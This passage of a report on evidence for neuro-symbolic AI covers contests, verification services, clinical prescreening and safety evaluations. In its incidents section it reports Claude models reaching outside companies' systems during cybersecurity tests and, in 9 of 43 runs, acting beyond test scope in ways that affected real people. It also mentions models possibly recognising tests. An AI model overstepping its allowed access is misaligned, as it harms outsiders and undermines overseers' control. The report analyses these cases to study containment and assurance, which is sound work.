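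Results differed widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks about preparing sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best planner solved 31. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner 34. Choosing the best of the three planners in each domain would give 253 solutions, more than Gemini's total, and adding Gemini to the choice would give 282. Since a program can check any plan with little computation, a user could run all four and keep whichever plan passes. This combination may be more useful than either approach alone, although much of its value would come from the language model.

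Planners have two other advantages. They typically solve a task within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips and, according to Corrêa and colleagues, orders of magnitude more energy. Some planners can also guarantee the shortest possible plan, which the language models cannot do, though the experiment accepted any valid plan. But the planners started with a complete PDDL description, which somebody has to write. A home robot would have to build one from what it sees and hears, and could make errors in formalising it.

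### Learning with and without a shield

In simulations, Alshiekh and colleagues measured how a shield affects learning by trial and error. In one, a car had to learn to drive around a block without hitting the walls. With a shield, it never crashed and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. A robot that had to visit places on a grid in a set order showed the same pattern.

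The shield's proof already ruled out crashes, so the faster learning is the more informative result. A safety restriction could easily have slowed learning. The shielded learner likely learned faster in part because it wasted no attempts on actions that end in a crash.

A more cautious shield can reduce the reward. In the earlier cliff example, a shield that guards against one brake failure keeps the car out of the last cell before the edge, because the car would still be moving when it got there and a failure would carry it over. A car that has to collect a parcel from that cell would stay safe but never complete its task.

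## Mathematics and puzzle contests from 2024 to 2026

Public contests give neural and neuro-symbolic systems the same problems and publish the scores, but they are not controlled experiments. Entrants choose their own training data, computing power and tools, and any of these could explain a difference in score. A contest can therefore show that a certain kind of system was able to do something by a certain date, but seldom which part of the system was responsible.

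### How AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry work

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. A solution must be a complete proof. Google DeepMind built AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof for problems of this kind. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean.

Suppose AlphaProof has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean starts with two known facts, a = 2m and b = 2n, and the goal of finding a whole number k such that a + b = 2k. The network might propose k = m × n. Lean allows this step and rewrites the goal as 2m + 2n = 2(m × n), which is false for most numbers, so no further step can finish the proof. If the network proposes k = m + n instead, the goal becomes 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), and one line of algebra completes the proof. As in AlphaGo, the network guides a tree search, here through partial proofs.

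Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, then uses Lean's results. When a branch ends in a proof that Lean accepts, training makes the network more likely to propose similar steps. The network therefore needs only statements to attempt, without human proofs to copy, and an argument that merely looks right earns no reward. For the hardest Olympiad problems, Google DeepMind continued this training during the contest, on variants of the problem that AlphaProof generated. AlphaProof can also propose lemmas, or intermediate results, and Chiatti and colleagues point out that a lemma from one problem may help to solve others.

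AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic engine that derives everything it can from a diagram using fixed rules of geometry. If the engine can't complete the proof, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram. For example, suppose triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might add D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then match the sides of triangles ABD and ACD, conclude that the triangles are congruent, and derive the equal angles.

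AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from Olympiads held between 2000 and 2022, close to the gold medallists' average of 25.9. But according to Peking University, it solved only 3 of 10 new problems that researchers had selected as suitable for contests. The gap is too large to be due to chance, although the researchers' choice of problems may have made the second test harder. The engine's rules guarantee that any finished proof is valid, but not that the system will find one.

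### From formal proofs to ordinary prose

In 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six IMO problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language, so the systems could not make mistakes in that step. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points with language models that read the official problems and wrote proofs in prose.

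| Year | System | Points | Proofs | Time | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Formal | Two to three days | Symbolic components, then mathematicians |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Prose | Students' time limit | IMO graders |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | Prose | Students' time limit | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Prose | Set time limit | IMO graders |

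The two 2025 systems needed no human translators and far less time than those of 2024, but they also differed in their underlying models, training and computing power, and they faced different problems. Their results therefore do not show that prose is a better medium than Lean. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions, found that publicly available models scored below 40 per cent on the 2025 IMO problems. The two laboratories' own models scored 83 per cent. All of these models wrote prose, yet the gap between their scores was much larger than the rise from 67 per cent in 2024 to 83 per cent in 2025.

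The IMO's president cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies' models had used or whether people had helped them (AFP, 2025). Epoch AI, a research group, argued that the result was a smaller advance than it seemed, because Gemini Deep Think had already solved a harder problem from the US Olympiad and the five IMO problems it solved were of easy to medium difficulty for the contest.

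In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Chen (2026) reported that dots-note-3.0, the lightest model in its family, scored a perfect 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 students achieved, according to GMA Network's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. By RedNote's account, the conditions were tighter than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, had to submit within a time limit, and sent their solutions to the IMO for grading.

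Commercially available models did about as well. Cline, a maker of coding tools, tested several on the 2026 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 for 12 cents. The median student scored 16. Solving Olympiad problems clearly no longer requires a proof checker, and may never have required one.

### Judging a prose proof

Trust in a prose proof depends on the reader's judgement. The investor Deedy Das also tried the 2026 problems on several models and reported 42 points for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The same model's best score in Cline's test was 35, with points lost on two problems. It may have written worse proofs for Cline, or Cline may have graded more strictly. A proof written in Lean would either pass or fail, so there would be no partial marks to dispute.

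Errors in judging matter most on hard problems. Suppose a judge accepts every correct proof and also 5 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right in 90 per cent of its attempts, about 1 accepted proof in 180 is wrong. If it is right in only 1 per cent of its attempts, the judge accepts 1 correct proof and about 5 wrong ones in every 100 attempts, so 83 per cent of the accepted proofs are wrong. In general, if a fraction r of attempts are correct and the judge accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong is

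(1 − r)f / (r + (1 − r)f)

A proof checker brings f close to zero, so a model can make thousands of attempts at a hard theorem without losing the right proof among plausible wrong ones. A checker also helps in training, because a model rewarded by a fallible judge can learn to write wrong proofs that the judge accepts.

Google DeepMind has built automatic graders whose marks correlate well with human graders' marks. This is useful for contests, where the graders can work from detailed marking guidelines. Open research problems, however, have no official solution to compare with, and a correct proof may be hundreds of pages long.

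### Lean-checked proofs in research

In late 2026, AI systems solved two major open problems and produced proofs that the software Lean could check. One was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many products, about 2.4 × 10^18 of them for a 20 × 20 table. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in a number of steps roughly proportional to the cube of the table's width. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the table's width. Anthropic and then OpenAI released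 AI-written proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions, according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

The other problem was the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be matched continuously, point for point, to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. The proof fills six papers, and Lean has checked the main result, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

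In both cases a language model did the creative work, and a small, fixed program can confirm the result. A mathematician who distrusts the companies or cannot follow the argument can run Lean on the proof. As with verified code, people still have to check the formal statements, but this is far easier than checking the proofs because the statements use standard definitions that many specialists know. Each confirmed proof covers only one theorem and is not evidence that the model is reliable on questions nobody has formalised.

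### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. In the first two versions, each task has two to six pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a hidden change. The system must identify the change and apply it to a new grid. No two tasks have the same rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and each task has too few examples to train a network in the usual way. ARC-AGI-2 leaves out tasks that a program could solve by brute force and usually combines two or more rules in one task. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the system must discover both the rules and the goal.

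Leading models now score close to full marks on all three. The percentages below are from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks.

| Model (date of result in 2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
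| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |

The last three rows show the risk of reading too much into any one benchmark. GPT-5.6 was almost as good as GPT-6.2 at grid puzzles but failed nearly all of the games.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two set-ups for the same model. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and its best score was 99.9 per cent.

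Astra recorded the games in its own compact notation, with entries for the lengths of mechanisms, the coordinates of controls and sequences of planned moves. When researchers also let it run code, it wrote separate programs for finding a path through a maze, for combat and for predicting the movements of guards, plus one that compared its predictions with what happened. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world, but stressed that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The notation is not a binding symbolic component, however, because the model can ignore what it has written.

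Tests of the same model with and without code execution give better evidence of its value. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that the company's framework, which lets a model write and run code as it works, raised GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2 by 10 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20. Imbue (2026) used an evolutionary method to raise Kimi K2.5's score to 2.8 times its original level and Gemini 3 Flash's to 1.8 times. Although both companies were testing their own products on the benchmark's public tasks, which may have appeared in training data, the gains are large. However, the models date from early 2026 or before, and a model that already scores 95 per cent has little room to improve.

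ARC Prize also runs a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, in which entries must run offline on limited hardware. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the live leaderboard and the final ranking each use a separate set of 120 unpublished tasks. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the final ranking rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026, when four teams passed 85 per cent.

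*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest 2026 entries, which scored 87.22 per cent on the live leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. Running a program on the example pairs exposes many wrong guesses, though a program can fit every example and still fail on the new grid. For the games, the agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices, including compressing the model to fit the hardware, rather than to any single component.

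### A program without a neural network

Case and Danger built AlexNot, a purely symbolic entry to ARC-AGI-2, to find out how far a system could get without a neural network (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning a short one that makes few errors.

To see why compression helps, suppose a task has three pairs of 10 × 10 grids in ten colours, and each output is the mirror image of its input. A program could reproduce the outputs by storing them, but this takes about 1,000 bits. If "mirror" is one of 64 built-in operations, naming it takes only 6 bits, and only this shorter program also works on a new grid. AlexNot evolves such programs, which people can read, by repeatedly altering and selecting candidates, with hand-built pattern matchers to suggest likely changes.

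AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the 120 public tasks, equivalent to 16 correct. Each task took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call this score on par with the top three of the 2025 contest. That comparison is generous, because ARC Prize lists those three at 24.03, 16.53 and 12.64 per cent on a different, unpublished set. With only 120 tasks, AlexNot's result is also compatible with a true success rate of about 8 to 21 per cent.

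Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. This is 7.5 percentage points above NVARC's winning score, for less than five minutes of extra computing. The true gain may be smaller or larger, because the live leaderboard and the 2025 final ranking use different tasks. If AlexNot kept its public score on the new tasks, and the two systems' successes were independent, the combined system would solve about 34 per cent. The actual score is close to that, which suggests that the two often succeed on different tasks. But by December 2026 the best contest entries, built on language models that write code, were solving nearly three times as many tasks as the combined system. Case and Danger describe their program as a proof of concept and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

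### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues against building human knowledge into AI systems, using the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building in what researchers knew helped at first, but progress then slowed, while search and learning kept improving as computing got cheaper. Sutton advises researchers to build systems that can make discoveries, and to stop building in what people have already discovered.

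Belle and Marcus argue against the related view that "scaling is all you need", though they do not discuss this essay. They observe that swapping one symbol for another makes no difference to a logical argument, whereas a slight change to a familiar problem can make a language model fail. They infer that a solver separate from the language model is necessary. They also argue that reliable answers about the world require a model of the world, which neuro-symbolic methods can provide, and they cite AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry as proof that the approach works.

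The contests mostly support Sutton's view of how to solve problems. AlphaGeometry's engine contained human-written rules of geometry, and within two years general language models were solving whole Olympiads without it. AlexNot's hand-built pattern matchers are very cheap to run, but they contributed only a few points on a benchmark where general models score above 90 per cent. Astra's notation fits Sutton's view because a trained network devised it without anyone supplying the symbols. It also fits Belle and Marcus's view that symbols are valuable for reasoning.

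Their stronger claim, that a separate solver is unavoidable, does not hold for Olympiad mathematics. OpenAI's 2025 model reached gold-medal level, and the company said it had no tools. Symbolic components may still have been used in training, for example to check the model's answers to practice problems. The companies publish too little about training to rule this out, and Marcus complains that nobody outside OpenAI knows much about how Astra works.

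The case for a separate checker is much stronger when people need to rely on the answer. Lean contains the rules of valid inference, not advice on how to prove VP ≠ VNP, so better networks don't make it obsolete and only give it more proofs to check. AlphaProof trained by repeatedly searching for proofs and learning from whether Lean accepted them, which is close to what Sutton recommends. For a research funder, this makes proof checkers and libraries of formal definitions a safer investment than expert-written methods for solving particular kinds of problem. The contests offer less guidance on subjects such as medicine or law, where a program often has no exact rule for marking an answer.

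## Evidence from systems in use

Companies already sell neuro-symbolic systems for tasks such as checking what a chatbot tells customers about refunds or searching cancer patients' records. These systems have to cope with badly written documents and busy staff, which laboratory tests usually leave out. But much of the evidence comes from suppliers, and few studies compare a system with its neural network alone.

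### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks is a service on Amazon's cloud platform that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. Its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which first appeared in November 2025.

A company sets up each policy once. A language model divides the policy document into passages and translates each into variables and rules in a logical language that solvers can process. If a rule is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing, since two passages may use different names for one fee. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. Staff can read the rules in structured English, correct them, and test them on cases that a solver generates.

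To check an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. If the three translations don't agree, the service withholds approval by default. If they agree, a solver looks for a situation that fits the policy and the premises but makes the conclusion false. The service approves the answer only if there is no such situation.

In Amazon's example, a park charges $50 for admission, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off, any discount carries a $10 fee, and a 10 per cent tax applies at the end. The park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but using them cuts the senior discount to 25 per cent. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season. The chatbot answers no, because the price without credits is 0.6 × $37.50 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. With credits, the price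 before tax rises to $38.125, but $15 of that can be covered by credits costing $9. The total is then $32.125, or $35.34 with tax, which is six cents less than the senior has. The solver found this case, so the service did not approve the chatbot's "no". Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged that answer correct.

The paper's main accuracy figure is "soundness" of more than 99 per cent. Despite the name, this is a measured rate and not a proof:

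soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all answers checked)

An and colleagues acknowledge that a service approving nothing would score 100 per cent, so they also report how many correct answers each method approved. Their main test used 563 question-and-answer pairs about 59 documents. They ran each pair three times, which gave 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about incorrect ones. The alternatives included LINC, another neuro-symbolic system, and language models that judged the answers directly.

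| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Language-model judge, three votes must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Language-model judge, extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

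Amazon's service met the company's 99 per cent target, but it approved only 15 per cent of the right answers, and about 1 in 18 of its approvals was wrong. LINC made fewer wrong approvals but failed to formalise 696 of the 1,689 cases.

Most of the service's advantage in soundness over the three-vote judge comes from approving fewer answers. Discarding half of the judge's approvals at random would leave about 183 right answers and 15 wrong ones, for a soundness of 99.1 per cent. That would also meet the target, with slightly more right answers than the 169 that Amazon's service approved. Discarding enough at random to leave 169 right answers would leave about 14 wrong ones, compared with the service's 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The solver's clearer benefit is that it can supply the rules behind a verdict, or a counterexample like the one with the park credits.

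Soundness also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong, which was a third of the time in the test. If a chatbot were wrong only 5 per cent of the time and the service treated right and wrong answers as it did in the test, soundness would rise to 99.9 per cent and about 1 approval in 160 would be wrong. A business therefore cannot assume Amazon's figure will apply to its own chatbot.

The figure leaves out the 962 decisions in which the service withheld a right answer. It also counts "unclear" and a false "this is wrong" as the same outcome, though an employee might act on the second. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by editing right ones, for instance by removing a condition, and they acknowledge that a chatbot's real mistakes may differ.

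In a smaller test, on Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules, which nobody had done in the earlier test. The policy begins by refusing refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions such as denied boarding. The language model had turned both passages into absolute rules, so the service classified a correct answer as impossible. Correcting such errors raised the share of correct answers that the service approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent, and reduced the number of wrong answers it approved from two to none. But the test contained only 18 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15 per cent. The researchers had also kept only about a third of the test cases separate from the correction work.

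A chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service approved from 9 to 46 per cent, though these figures don't measure how many answers were right. In another test, the service approved 23.6 per cent of answers after up to ten revisions, and a three-vote language-model judge rejected more than two fifths of those. The judge's rejections are not an error rate, because it also rejects many right answers. Still, repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to pass. Of 14 questions that the documents could not answer, the service eventually approved answers to only 1, while the judge approved answers to 9.

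Amazon's own researchers produced all these figures using test sets. An and colleagues mention customers in education, finance and logistics but report no error rates from those customers' use of the service.

### Prescreening patients for cancer trials

Few adults with cancer join clinical trials, partly because staff must read long medical records to find those who may be eligible. At an October 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), So Hee Ahn of the University of Pennsylvania presented a study of a neuro-symbolic system that helped staff with this prescreening for a national prostate cancer trial. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026) reports gains in efficiency and in the diversity of eligible patients, but gives no figures.

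The study appears to be the one registered as *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction*. According to BiotechHunter's copy of the registration, the study has 300 participants, and software from the company Mendel ranks them by how many eligibility criteria they meet. DecenTrialz's copy lists Mendel as a collaborator and describes a comparison with historical controls, meaning earlier prescreening without the software. Other changes since then, in staff or patients, could also affect the result.

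A randomised trial published in Nature Communications (Parikh, Kolla, Beothy and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. It used existing records from 355 patients with colorectal or non-small-cell lung cancer to compare trained research staff working alone with staff helped by a neuro-symbolic language model. Accuracy was 76.5 per cent with the AI and 71.1 per cent without it, so the AI removed roughly a fifth of the errors. It saved almost no time, since staff spent an average of 37.4 minutes on each record with it and 37.8 without it.

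Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that staff working with AI were the most accurate, in a comparison that included the AI alone. The AI helped most with biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily, limited performance in some other areas.

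The trial is evidence that AI can help staff, but not that the symbolic component was responsible, because none of the three arms used an ordinary language model. The choice of records may also have favoured the software, because each patient needed at least five documents in Mendel's database, according to Syfrah's copy of the trial's registration. Lead author Ravi Parikh disclosed stock in Mendel, and consulting work and research funding from the company, in a statement published with ASCO's *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*. He also conducted the October interview with Ahn. Random assignment reduces the risk that these interests influenced the result, but a repeat by researchers without such interests would be valuable.

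Loaiza-Bonilla, Yost and Kurnaz compared a neuro-symbolic system with language models alone and reported favourable results for matching patients to trials. The supplier, Massive Bio (2026), says its system matched patients four times faster than conventional methods in a study of 3,804 patients, and that oncologists confirmed more than 17,000 matches. The speed claim depends heavily on what the system is compared with. CancerNetwork's *Closing the Trial Access Gap* (2026) puts manual screening at about 120 minutes per patient, whereas staff in the randomised trial needed less than 38 minutes per record without AI, though their task was different. The number of matches is also a poor measure of the benefit to patients. There were more than four matches per patient, and patients can generally join only one trial at a time, so most matches cannot have led to enrolment.

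### Verified software under attack

Suppliers have little reason to look hard for failures in their own products, unlike red teams, which are groups of experts hired to attack a system. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used red teams in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. Researchers rebuilt software for a small quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Before the rebuild, attackers could have taken over the helicopter easily. Afterwards, DARPA gave the red team control of a non-critical part of the helicopter's computer system, and the team could not reach the flight-critical parts from there.

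The main barrier to attackers was seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs in separate compartments. A machine-checked proof shows that the kernel's code meets its specification. The researchers did not verify all the other software on board, because the design only had to stop a break-in in one compartment from spreading. The proof assumes that the processor works as documented and does not cover whether the helicopter flies well or goes to the right place.

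In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cites HACMS as proof that verified software can be "meaningfully secure". That is fair, though HACMS did not verify a neural network. Its results support putting a network inside a verified container that limits the damage the network can do, but they give no reason to trust the network's answers.

### How evaluators judge neural systems

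Most AI systems in use have no specification that they could be proved to meet. Their developers collect evidence from tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models, and outside evaluators then assess whether it supports the developers' conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Anthropic rated this risk low, up from very low in February. It based the rating on several judgements of probability, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more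 often than the company believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in October for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They based the review solely on the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

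Reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities may not last, because the next model may be more capable. For example, METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A proof would not weaken as models became more capable, but it would need a formal specification of catastrophic harm, which does not yet exist.

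### Failures that a rule could have caught

Recent incidents suggest how many real failures formal rules could prevent. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but for eleven months they did not run on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It is easy to state a rule that no reply leaves the system until a classifier has processed the conversation, and engineers could enforce it by making the classifier part of the only route out. This would guarantee that the classifier ran, but not that it recognised every dangerous request.

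A simple rule would also have helped in four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A firewall blocking all traffic out of the test network would have contained the models, whatever they believed or intended.

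The intended limit is harder to specify in the third case. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so a ban would have changed the test. The institute no longer allows such access as standard. It could have limited the model to approved websites, but a site the model needs to read may also have a form that reaches a stranger. "Stay within the intended scope" is a reasonable instruction for a person, but to turn it into a specification, the testers would have to foresee which actions might affect outsiders.

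Formal rules would therefore have worked best where the system around the model failed, either because a filter did not run or because there was a connection that should not have existed. Engineers already know how to enforce such rules with firewalls and configuration checks. These incidents are a good reason to use existing methods more carefully, but a weaker reason to fund new neuro-symbolic research.

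### Selection, controls and unreported failures

Organisations tend to try neuro-symbolic systems where the rules are already explicit, and they have more reason to announce a success than a failure. If 20 hospitals each test a useless system, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one hospital can announce a success. Someone who hears only from that hospital cannot tell that the system is useless. Registering every trial in advance helps because it leaves a record of the tests whose results are never published.

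Control groups are scarce partly because buyers have little reason to pay for them. A hospital wants to know whether a product works better than its present methods, which does not require testing a version with the symbolic part removed. A research funder does have a reason to pay for that test, since it has to choose which component to develop.

A supplier may have no incidents to report only because it has not searched its records thoroughly. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in transcripts that it noticed it had missed only while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

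Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or refute. Formal specifications could supply some of these claims. For example, an auditor can test whether every reply passes through a classifier, but only if the company gives access to the system and its records.

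## Literature reviews and expert surveys

Hundreds of papers report results for neuro-symbolic systems, and citing only a few of them can make the approach look very strong or very weak. A systematic review guards against this because the reviewers set rules for which papers to include before they look at the results.

### How a systematic review works

Reviewers start with a question, search databases for listed terms, and use titles and abstracts to discard irrelevant records. They read the remaining papers in full and keep those that meet the inclusion criteria. They then code each paper by recording the same facts about it, such as the method, the test and the strength of the evidence. In the strictest reviews, the team publicly registers its plan in advance, and two people independently screen every record.

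Mättas and colleagues, whose survey mainly covers work from 2020 to mid-2026, followed most of these steps. They collected 968 records, used software to rank them by likely relevance, and kept 375. Of these, 152 papers supplied 313 coded entries, and the rest served as background. Each entry records an aim, a way of joining the neural and symbolic parts, and the purpose the combination serves, so one paper can supply several entries. The team did not register a plan or have two people screen the records independently.

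Some of the survey's classifications are questionable. For example, it lists John Hopfield's 1982 paper on associative memory among methods in which symbolic knowledge shapes training, but the survey's introduction places the paper in the neural tradition.

### Measured, proved or only claimed

The survey's most useful feature is its tags for the evidence behind each claim. "Measured" means a paper describes an experiment supporting the claim, and "formal" means it gives a theorem or checked property under stated assumptions. "Claimed" means the researchers assert something without testing or proving it, and "not evaluated" means they did not examine it. Adding up the tags in the survey's evidence tables, where an entry can have more than one, gives these totals.

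| Aim | Measured | Formal | Claimed | Not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 127 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Understandability | 41 | 6 | 29 | 7 |
| Reliability | 54 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Ethics | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Of the tags for understandability, 43 per cent are "claimed" or "not evaluated", although advocates often present transparency as the great strength of neuro-symbolic AI. For reliability, the figure is 9 per cent, and almost a third of the reliability tags are formal.

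The 54 "measured" tags are weaker evidence than they look, because a careful comparison with a strong neural baseline gets the same tag as a small test on a toy task.

The formal results are narrow in scope, and the proofs typically cover particular components rather than whole systems. Before accepting a guarantee, Mättas and colleagues ask which property the researchers specified, what they assumed about the environment, which components the proof covers, and what limits the method has. Limited scope is the most common weakness in the reliability table, with 51 mentions, compared with 29 for the risk that a rule, program or other symbolic object is wrong and 25 for extra cost.

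Proofs about a system's components do not automatically extend to the whole system. Suppose engineers prove that a car's braking controller is safe as long as the route planner never requests more than 50 km/h on a bend. They also prove that the planner always finds a legal route. If the legal limit on some bend is 60 km/h, both proofs are correct but the car can still crash. Marra and colleagues call it a research challenge for the field to determine when guarantees on components extend to a complete system.

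Mättas and colleagues also warn against treating mitigation as a guarantee. If a filter lets through no forbidden outputs in 1,000 independent tests, the true rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 a day for a service that produces a million outputs daily. Only a proof could rule them out. They call systems with measurements but no proof "bounded" or "hardened". They go slightly too far when they describe enforcement during use as mitigation in general. Their own table has five formal tags for such methods, and a shield does give a guarantee if its model of the environment is right.

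In the ethics table, only two of the survey's 65 combinations of aim, method and job met the bar. One contains a single paper, on building rules into the training of a planning system. The other contains four papers on human oversight, including an accountability assessment for self-driving cars, and half of the tags for those four papers are "claimed". Mättas and colleagues set a high bar for accountability, but they still regard the shortage as a finding. The field has many papers on principles and few working systems. A funder could read this as a neglected opportunity or as a sign that the methods do not suit the problem, and counting papers cannot show which reading is right.

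### How entry rules shape the findings

Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, searched more than 10,000 papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022 and found 54 that used neuro-symbolic methods mainly to make AI more trustworthy. Of these, 52 were about interpretability (how well people can understand a system's workings), one was about fairness, and one was about safety.

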